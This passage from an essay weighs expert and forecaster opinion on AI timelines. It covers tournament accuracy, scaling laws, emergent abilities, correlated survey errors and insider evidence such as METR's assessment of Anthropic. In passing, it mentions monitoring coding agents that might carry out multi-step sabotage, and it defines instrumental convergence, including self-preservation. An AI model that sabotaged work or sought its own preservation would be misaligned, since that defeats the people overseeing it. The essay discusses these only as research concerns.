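| B | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 15 |
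| D | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Average error | | 10 | 15 |

The fast forecaster had the smaller error but gave the same answer for every benchmark. The slow forecaster ranked the benchmarks perfectly but was 15 points too low on each. Adding 15 points to each of the slow forecaster's answers would eliminate the error, but adding a fixed number of points to every answer wouldn't help the fast forecaster. If progress had been slower, with gains of 35, 25, 15 and 5 points, the slow forecaster would have been exactly right and the fast one wrong by an average of 15 points.

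The four XPT outcomes can't distinguish skilled forecasters from those who simply expected fast progress everywhere, because AI did better than expected on all four. Forecasts about the economy are more useful. Someone who expected fast progress everywhere would also have predicted large effects on GDP and employment, so a forecaster who predicted rapid benchmark gains but small economic effects showed some ability to tell the two apart. Todd predicted both, although he still underestimated the benchmark gains.

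An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Shifting every forecast toward faster progress would have improved the benchmark forecasts and made the others worse. Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still contain errors of this kind. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions in which probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but systematic errors remained in some areas with important consequences.

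Skill at short-range forecasting might not extend to dates decades away. In the XPT, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore sees little reason so far to prefer the most accurate participants' long-term risk estimates. Those estimates were of catastrophe, including from causes other than AI, so they don't directly show whether accurate forecasters expect human-level AI sooner. But in the AI Digest survey, too, accuracy over one year differed little between people who gave early dates and those who gave late ones.

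A modest connection could also produce a correlation near zero. Suppose true forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with long-run views, but scores on 38 questions are such a rough measure of skill that their correlation with it is only 0.5. If the errors in the scores are unrelated to people's long-run views, we should expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With 169 participants, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about that size, so the tournament could have missed a real link.

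More questions would help, and AI forecasters could now answer them cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. However, nobody knows how fast their accuracy declines on less traditional ones. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty with superforecasters.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the odds shift toward the experts by a factor of 9, but this would again favor forecasters who tend to predict fast progress. If he hasn't, the odds shift toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09. Neither result would do much to distinguish skill from a tendency to predict fast or slow progress.

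Questions on which AI progresses less than expected would better test whether the experts' advantage in the XPT came from understanding AI. If it did, experts should sometimes correctly expect less progress than superforecasters do. There are few opportunities to check this, because superforecasters gave the lower forecast in 86% of the cases where the two groups differed significantly in the first LEAP surveys. The main exception is AI-discovered drugs, which superforecasters expect to bring in 45% of sales from recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

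Self-driving cars offer an earlier test. The median expert expected them to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, and the median superforecaster expected 2%. If the share stays near 2% while AI continues to exceed forecasts in mathematics and coding, the experts' lead on the XPT benchmarks will look more like the result of a general tendency to predict fast progress. A share near 7% would be stronger evidence in the experts' favour than another benchmark result, because regulation and the cost of vehicles also affect the adoption of self-driving cars.

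## Who foresaw scaling and emergence?

Someone with a good reason to expect fast progress should be able to state it in advance. Several people did so before 2022, arguing that neural networks would keep improving with more data and computing power. Some also expected larger networks to gain new abilities. Many of these people were ML authors, so the researcher choosing between the tool and the theory has a weaker argument for trusting her own side over the ML authors than if they had all belonged to the safety community.

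### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and averaging over a large amount of text gives the model's overall loss. A scaling law for computing power has the form

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*).

*C* is the number of operations used in training, and *L*(*C*) is the loss on text the model has not seen. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant *a* sets the size of the loss that training can remove, and *b* sets how quickly that loss shrinks as *C* grows.

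In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a version with *b* at about 0.05 and no *L*₀. Their curve gives a loss of about 2.66 for a model trained with one petaflop-day of computing (roughly 10²⁰ operations) and 1.68 for one trained with ten thousand times as much. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token, *e*^(−*L*), rises from 7% to 19%.

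Doubling the computing power lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Doubling only the model's size or only its data also lowers the loss by just a few percent, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The gains are small for the resources they take, but they are regular enough that a company can predict the result of a large training run from much smaller ones. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

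Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the loss followed this curve, and warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the curve. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason as unclear. Anyone who extends the curve is therefore relying on its past regularity, much as other forecasters do when they extend a trend.

### The early believers

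In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. These last three, which scaling combines, already had plenty of support, but so did many other approaches.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu then measured how error changes with the amount of training data. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger parts of the same datasets, roughly doubling the amount each time. This took about 50 years of processor time in total. In all four areas, error fell along a curve like the one above, with data in place of computing power.

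According to the curves Hestness and colleagues fitted, halving the error takes about ten times as much data in speech recognition, 225 times as much in translation and 36,000 times as much in modelling text word by word. Better model designs reduced the error for a given amount of data, but did not make it fall faster with more data. Hestness and colleagues described it as "widely believed" that more data and larger models would improve accuracy, so a modest belief in scaling was already mainstream by 2017.

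*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended this work by choosing target error rates and calculating how much data each would require. Language tasks needed the most. A forecaster who wants a date must also predict when someone will collect that much data and pay to train on it.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error), made a more sweeping argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed, but it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a typical project. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen describes how researchers are tempted to build expert knowledge into their systems, which search and learning then outperform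 again.

Sutton worked at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, and was about as established as an ML researcher can be. Although he believed in computing power, he argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end because they learn from human text instead of from the results of their own actions.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, extended the measurements to language models over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also came close to predicting emergence when they wrote that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, just as we can't tell from steady economic growth which technologies people are inventing. The boundary between the mainstream and safety communities was already hard to draw, as they thanked both Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and two forecasters from the safety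 community, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, for comments.

The boldest version came from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer widely read in the safety community. After GPT-3's release, Branwen (2020) argued in *The scaling hypothesis* that neural networks would generalise better and show new abilities as they absorbed more data and computing power. Branwen describes the *scaling hypothesis* as the idea that intelligence results from simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, and credits it to a few early neural network researchers and some later ones in deep learning. In a follow-up, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Branwen observed that people now dismissed GPT-3's results as obvious engineering, and that performance was still improving with scale along the same trend.

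Branwen also thought in 2020 that Google's AI groups did not believe in scaling the way Sutskever and Dario Amodei did at OpenAI. If so, leading ML laboratories disagreed about scaling. The safety community was divided too. Yudkowsky had expected a few deep insights to matter more than computing power. A LessWrong essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that GPT-3's successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It expected them to improve at abstract reasoning but remain weak at it, and the improvement to have little effect.

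That prediction looks badly wrong now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Its defenders could say that developers achieved this partly by training models to reason at length, not only by making GPT-3 larger. But the essay forecast what larger language models would be able to do, and those models are still language models.

The advocates of scaling also made mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional computing power on larger models. Given ten times as much computing power, they advised making the model 5.4 times as large but using only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. By then, companies had trained several very large models on too little data.

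None of these early works predicted when a particular ability would appear. They deserve credit for explaining why AI would improve, but an alignment researcher can't use them to show that anyone knew how soon. We also remember them, like the pioneers of neural networks, partly because they turned out to be right.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

An alignment researcher who wanted to defer to mainstream ML opinion on scaling in 2022 would have had to find out what that opinion was, which was difficult even for people in the field. Between May and June of that year, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, answered questions about their own views and then guessed how their colleagues would answer.

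For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked NLP researchers whether existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and perceived opinion.

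Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues calculated the average from the middle of each range. Using midpoints could shift the average by at most 10 percentage points, so it can't explain a 30-point gap.

The low response rate is a more serious concern. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified by publishing at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years. Americans were overrepresented, and many people heard about the survey through Twitter. But for the true figure to be 47%, about 49% of those who didn't respond would have to agree, almost three times the rate among those who did. Differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

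Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models did not reflect what most researchers thought. People excited about a new model post about it, while those who think it will solve some problems but not others have less to announce. Across the survey, respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses about their colleagues' views had the largest average error.

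The 17% is easy to misread, because someone could expect larger models to keep gaining abilities for decades and still doubt that they would solve every important problem with existing techniques. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI. Half thought that at least some important problems would require representations based on linguistic theory, a view that has looked less likely to be right with each new generation of models.

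A researcher who relied on the field's impression of itself in 2022 would have thought that opinion on this statement was about evenly split, but roughly five in six of the respondents who took a side rejected it. The mistaken impression might, by luck, have served her better than the true figure, since models built without linguistic theory went on to solve many of the field's standard problems. Still, someone who says "the field thinks *X*" may be reporting only what the loudest people in it think, so an alignment researcher should look for a survey before giving such a claim any weight.

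### Will scaling lead to AGI?

A more recent survey seems to show strong mainstream doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field in March 2025. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on it from summer 2024 and surveyed the society's community. Two-thirds of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation.

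AAAI (2025) reports that 76% of those who answered the question people usually cite thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in producing AGI. That may not be 76% of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with physical bodies. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, between about 150 and 260 people answered them, and they may have been the ones with the strongest opinions.

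The question was also about methods, not about when AGI would arrive. A respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could answer "very unlikely", and so could one who thought AGI was impossible. The 76% therefore doesn't show that respondents expected AGI to arrive late.

Since the survey, AI systems have won gold at the mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's agents have found a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and coding agents do engineering work that once took people days. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed at open-ended research. These results don't settle the question, which depends on what "current AI approaches" means. Developers have made models more capable by training them on problems with checkable answers and by letting them work for longer. Advocates of scaling would call this another kind of scaling, while sceptics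 would call it the new idea that scaling needed, although the first models trained this way came out before AAAI published its report.

If AGI arrives, the two sides could still disagree about whether scaling produced it, and if it doesn't, advocates of scaling can say that developers haven't scaled far enough. To avoid this, the two sides need to agree beforehand on what counts. They could specify, for example, that a system uses current approaches if it is a neural network that developers first train on text and then improve by trial and error, whatever tools it uses.

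Respondents to the same survey also estimated what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules. AAAI reports that 62% said at least half. Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language. This is evidence that many respondents underestimated how far neural networks could go without explicit rules, although olympiad problems are only one kind of reasoning and symbolic proof checkers have been useful for verifying later AI results.

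### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Even someone who believed in scaling and knew a future model's loss could not work out from it what the model would be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, scores on short arithmetic problems were close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), then rose sharply.

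If abilities really appear without warning, forecasts based on today's models are unreliable, and so are safety plans that rely on spotting a dangerous ability while it is still weak. In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that the apparent jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

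For example, if a model gets each of a task's *n* steps right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Accuracy on each step rises by only nine percentage points from the top row to the bottom. On the 10-step task the model seems to improve steadily, but on the 50-step task it goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than half the time. If researchers gave the 90% model a hundred different 50-step tasks, it would have a 60% chance of failing them all, and they might conclude that it lacked the ability.

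Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also made emergence appear in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

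This is a convincing account of many of the jumps, but they still matter because a harsh score is often the relevant one. A program that is 98% correct may not run, and a company can't hand a 50-step job to an agent that finishes it one time in two hundred. The alignment researcher's tool for monitoring coding agents isn't needed until agents can complete every step of an act of sabotage.

Smooth improvement in per-step accuracy also doesn't make jumps in task success easy to forecast, because a small error in predicting accuracy can produce a large error in predicting success. Suppose a forecaster predicts that next year's model will get 98% of steps right, and is off by one percentage point. The chance of finishing a 50-step task is 36% at 98% accuracy, but 22% at 97% and 61% at 99%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't repair them. A model with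 95% accuracy that corrects half its mistakes would succeed 28% of the time instead of 8%, so forecasters also need to predict how well models will correct their mistakes.

Research since 2025 has complicated this picture. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly, changing only their random starting values. On some tasks, the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that learned the skill and one that did not. The share that learned it rose gradually with model size. Someone who trains one model of each size, as companies do with their largest models, could therefore see a sudden jump because one run happened to succeed. On this account, the jump reflects a real difference in skill and not only the scoring method, but the odds of learning the skill change smoothly with size.

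Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed how well the results of smaller models predict larger models' performance on particular tasks. In their 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they found the expected smooth relationship in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could alter it completely. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 fits this result. OpenAI predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems well, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict, including one on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

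An ability that is hard to predict can arrive earlier than experts expect, as mathematics did, or later, as folding laundry did. Emergence is therefore a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, and a researcher who wants to move it earlier needs separate evidence. But people in the safety community often conclude from emergence that abilities will arrive early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, lists unpredictability among the things that make every risk worse, because abilities often emerge faster than experts expect.

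### What benchmark records can support

Loss on a fixed kind of text has been the most predictable measure of AI progress. Broad benchmark trends come next. Forecasts that extended these trends by a year or so have been fairly accurate, though more often too low than too high. The date a particular ability appears has been much harder to predict. Averaging over many tasks partly cancels the individual errors, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know when agents will be able to run their own experiments.

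People began trying to predict benchmark scores from scale soon after GPT-3's release. A forum post called *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolated GPT-3's results on 63 tests to larger models. Its author had only eight model sizes to work with, fitted a few of the trends formally, judged the rest by eye, and warned readers not to rely on the numbers. Forecasters today have far more results, but the tests now keep changing.

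A benchmark stops being informative once the best systems get nearly everything right, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data. Researchers then introduce a harder benchmark, so a forecaster who wants a trend longer than two years has to join the old results to the new ones.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to relate AI systems' training compute to the length of tasks they can complete, but found too little public data. Of the 62 systems in the dataset, which runs to August 2026, only seven had both figures. METR had not measured task length for any of the 35 systems with downloadable weights, and Costa had no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026. A scaling law for real-world tasks needs both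 figures for the same systems, so nobody outside the companies can fit a reliable one to recent models.

Revising a test can also change its scale. Costa compared seven systems that METR measured on both an older and a newer version of its tasks, and estimated that a fourfold increase in task length on the old version corresponded to a 5.3-fold increase on the new one. With so few systems, the uncertainty is large, from 4.1 to 6.9. But a forecaster who combines results from the two versions without correcting for this could mistake a change in the test for a change in the speed of progress.

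Costa also found that METR produced 73% of the quantitative results in the collection, partly because the audit was designed to study METR's measure. The concern is still reasonable, because many influential forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, depend on METR's task lengths. If these tasks are easier for AI than ordinary work of the same length, every forecast that uses them will be too early by a similar amount, and more measurements of the same kind won't reveal the error.

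A benchmark record can support a forecast such as "on this version of this test, scored in this way, the best system will probably reach 80% to 90% by next December". This helps the researcher plan the two-year tool, because she can check every few months whether coding agents are approaching the abilities it is meant to monitor. For the fifteen-year theory, she would have to extend the record through several generations of benchmarks that don't exist yet, then guess what a high score on the last of them would mean. ML researchers who extend the record that far face the same problem, and their experience of training models does little to solve it.

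## Are the opinions independent, and who has seen the evidence?

An ML researcher may learn little about AI in 2047 from training models. Combining many researchers' guesses tends to cancel their errors, but only if they make different mistakes. AI Impacts' 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. If most of them overlooked the same thing, asking more researchers wouldn't help.

### How many opinions a survey contains

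Suppose the error in each respondent's date has a shared part, perhaps because everyone has read the same papers, and an individual part. The individual parts cancel in a large average, but the shared part stays. Let *r* be the correlation between two respondents' errors, which here is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of *n* answers has an error with variance

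σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

An average of *m* fully independent answers has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions,

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,580 respondents and a correlation of 0.3 between any two respondents' errors, the survey average would be about as reliable as the average of three or four people whose errors were uncorrelated (1,580/474.7, or about 3.3).

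| Respondents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 19.8 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent answers never exceeds 1/*r*, however many people answer. Suppose the individual errors are typically 15 years and the shared error is typically 10 years, so *r* is about 0.31. An average of ten answers is then typically off by 11.1 years, and an average of 1,580 answers by 10.0 years.

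Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI timelines, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Researchers can't estimate *r* from the survey answers, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. Respondents could disagree by decades and still be 20 years too late on average. Researchers can detect a shared error only after the events have happened. The Millennium Prize question suggests such errors can be large, since every group on the LEAP panel made about the same mistake.

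This quantifies Goldman's point that agreement only counts if the experts are at least partly independent. It also shows why it helps to look outside ML for more evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, another 1,580 ML authors would add less than 0.01 to the effective number of opinions, while ten people from another field would add 2.7 if they were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated to the ML authors'.

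Such a field may be hard to find. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, Daniel Filan warned that people might be repeating an old mistake with language models. Many had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. ML researchers and the safety community both follow the latest breakthrough, so they could easily make this mistake together.

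### One forecast, counted many times

Opinions are also correlated when people copy them from each other. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quoted AI timelines had worked them out for themselves. They might become overconfident by treating one another's dates as independent when everything they knew came from about ten people.

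In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong about the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other source. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The survey's organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because they thought its members relied on similar assumptions. One reader was surprised that so few respondents deferred to AI Impacts' surveys, but thought this was a good thing.

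The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical of either forum, and the survey didn't ask how much weight they gave each source. They probably also deferred more than they reported, because "myself" is a flattering answer. One person who discussed the results admitted that even views they thought of as their own owed a lot to the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given.

Suppose an alignment researcher asks 20 colleagues when they expect transformative AI, and 15 of them have taken their date from Cotra. In 2022, when Cotra made her median ten years earlier, the average of the 20 would have become 7.5 years earlier, although only one person had reconsidered the evidence. The researcher might think that most of her field had changed its mind.

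She can protect herself by asking colleagues where their dates come from. One of Clarke's examples of a clear answer is much more informative than "2030" alone. The person explains that they got that date by putting their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, but hadn't studied the model enough to know whether they accepted its assumptions.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic also moved many people toward shorter timelines, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). A researcher who has already read the report learns from these people's revisions only how other informed people interpreted it.

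### Who joins each group, and what they gain

People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on its safety, so the safety community's predicted dates can be early even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose ML students' predicted dates for human-level AI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, and everyone with a date before 2040 goes into safety. The average is 2035 among those who join and 2055 among the rest. These averages differ by 20 years even though both groups have seen the same evidence.

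*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that safety researchers were more inclined than academics or people in industry to agree that existing ML paradigms can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.6, academics 2.4 and people in industry 2.3. Safety researchers were also much less inclined to agree that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, averaging 1.9 against the academics' 3.2.

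We can't tell from these averages whether people went into safety work because they expected capabilities to arrive early or came to expect this once they were there. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Probably just seven of the ten answered these questions, since all nine of the group's published averages are multiples of one seventh.

Once people work in safety, their jobs, funding and friendships may depend partly on others taking powerful AI seriously, which also pushes their forecasts earlier. Some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes. But safety researchers also have motives to forecast later dates. Someone who has started on a theory that will take fifteen years to develop, or who fears what AI will do, would be glad to learn that powerful AI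 is decades away.

Academics may be biased in the other direction, towards later dates, because they want their own methods to succeed and may worry about seeming credulous to colleagues who remember the failed predictions of the 1960s. The evidence for this bias is indirect. Half the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 expected some important problems to require linguistic theory, and the academics whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed were more sceptical of explosive progress than company researchers were. Academics could hold these views because they are protecting their methods or because they are more aware of the difficulties. Fear of ridicule should matter less in ESPAI than in a newspaper interview, because readers of the results don't see who gave which answer.

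Selection also affects who answers a survey, though this probably matters less than who enters each field. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reports that a handful of people wrote to make sure safety-minded colleagues had received their ESPAI invitations, while others refused to take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such refusals might account for 10% of those who didn't respond, though Grace doubts the share is so high. At 10%, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them expected HLMI 20 years later than everyone else, including them would move the average date by only about 1.7 years.

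Company staff have the most obvious conflict of interest, since many own shares in their employers. They also spend their days with people who chose to work on the most ambitious systems. Both push their forecasts toward earlier dates. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic.

An alignment researcher can't correct for these biases by subtracting a fixed number of years, because nobody has measured how large they are. She can instead give more weight to opinions that go against a person's interests or starting view. A safety researcher who, after years in the field, expects AI later than before has probably responded to some evidence, and so has an academic critic of language models who now expects AI soon. It is harder to tell what evidence people have responded to when they repeat the view that brought them into their field.

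### Familiarity with safety is a different matter

People in the safety community sometimes dismiss ML researchers' opinions because those researchers haven't read the arguments. Field's results partly support this objection. Of the experts surveyed, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. (The abstract says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is inconsistent with the 63%.) Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

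This is a reason to give less weight to an ML researcher's opinion about risk, but it gives very little reason to discount their forecasts of capabilities, because someone can predict next year's coding scores without knowing what instrumental convergence is. Field also found that safety researchers knew slightly less about some technical ML concepts than other respondents, which might matter more for forecasting capabilities. The link between familiarity and concern doesn't show that reading the arguments makes people worried, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read them.

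The survey had a 10% response rate, and two-thirds of respondents were academics. It asked when people wanted AGI to be built, not when they expected it. A researcher who cites it to justify ignoring the dates ML researchers predict is using evidence about one kind of expertise to judge another.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Most ML conference authors and most alignment researchers have not seen the leading companies' unreleased models, training results or internal tests. If these bear strongly on how soon AI will automate research, both groups are forecasting without some of the best evidence.

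METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

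Part of METR's estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean that earlier scores understated how capable Anthropic's models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

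Most of the remaining evidence is not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would be especially useful for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure what it meant, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

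An outsider who accepts METR's estimate is therefore deferring to METR, and there are good reasons to do so. The evaluators controlled their own conclusions and gave a wide range. They also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. And only one team saw the data, however many forecasters rely on the report.

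Training compute is another example. Companies rarely publish it, so forecasters have relied on outside estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. A commenter there points out that the largest models could still have used more.

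Mainstream and safety forecasters often use the same public estimates of how much compute companies use, so both can make the same error. Suppose a company's models improve as much as they would from a hundredfold increase in compute with no change in algorithms. Outsiders think the company used 20 times as much compute, so they attribute the remaining factor of 5 to better algorithms. If it really used 5 times as much, algorithms contributed a factor of 20. Forecasters who expect progress to slow sharply when investment runs out would then be too pessimistic, because less of the progress depended on investment. But a forecaster who assumes that human-level AI needs a fixed amount of compute, and ignores better algorithms, would think companies were closer to that amount than they are and might predict too early a date.

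### Inside knowledge and inside interest

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, now has 1,386 signatories from those companies. If the signatories' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their opinions together carry as much information as 3.3 independent ones, which is also the figure for the survey. The correlation could be lower between companies, because staff at OpenAI and Google see different internal results. It could also be higher, because everyone signed the same text and many had probably discussed it with colleagues.

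An incentive to be optimistic makes a claim of fast progress less informative, but not worthless. Suppose an employee would say that automation is close 90% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that automation is close would move to 60% on hearing the claim. If the employee instead said that automation isn't close, which would happen 10% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't, the probability would fall to 20%. An employee's doubts about fast progress should therefore count for more than another employee's enthusiasm.

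The statement requests tools for slowing AI development, and these could cost the companies money, so it isn't simply an advertisement. But it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signatories include Anthropic's CEO and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so few employees can have risked much by signing. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders take rapid automation seriously, but weaker evidence about when it will happen.

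Some personal comments on the statement also count against treating insiders as reliable forecasters. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Rahtz evidently couldn't predict that pace even with access to internal results.

Companies can also have reasons to understate progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public report of August 2026 with its private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

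Even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter when a company has set itself a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This shows why an alignment researcher shouldn't assume that every company statement exaggerates, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic chose its wording to avoid concluding that the threshold had been crossed.

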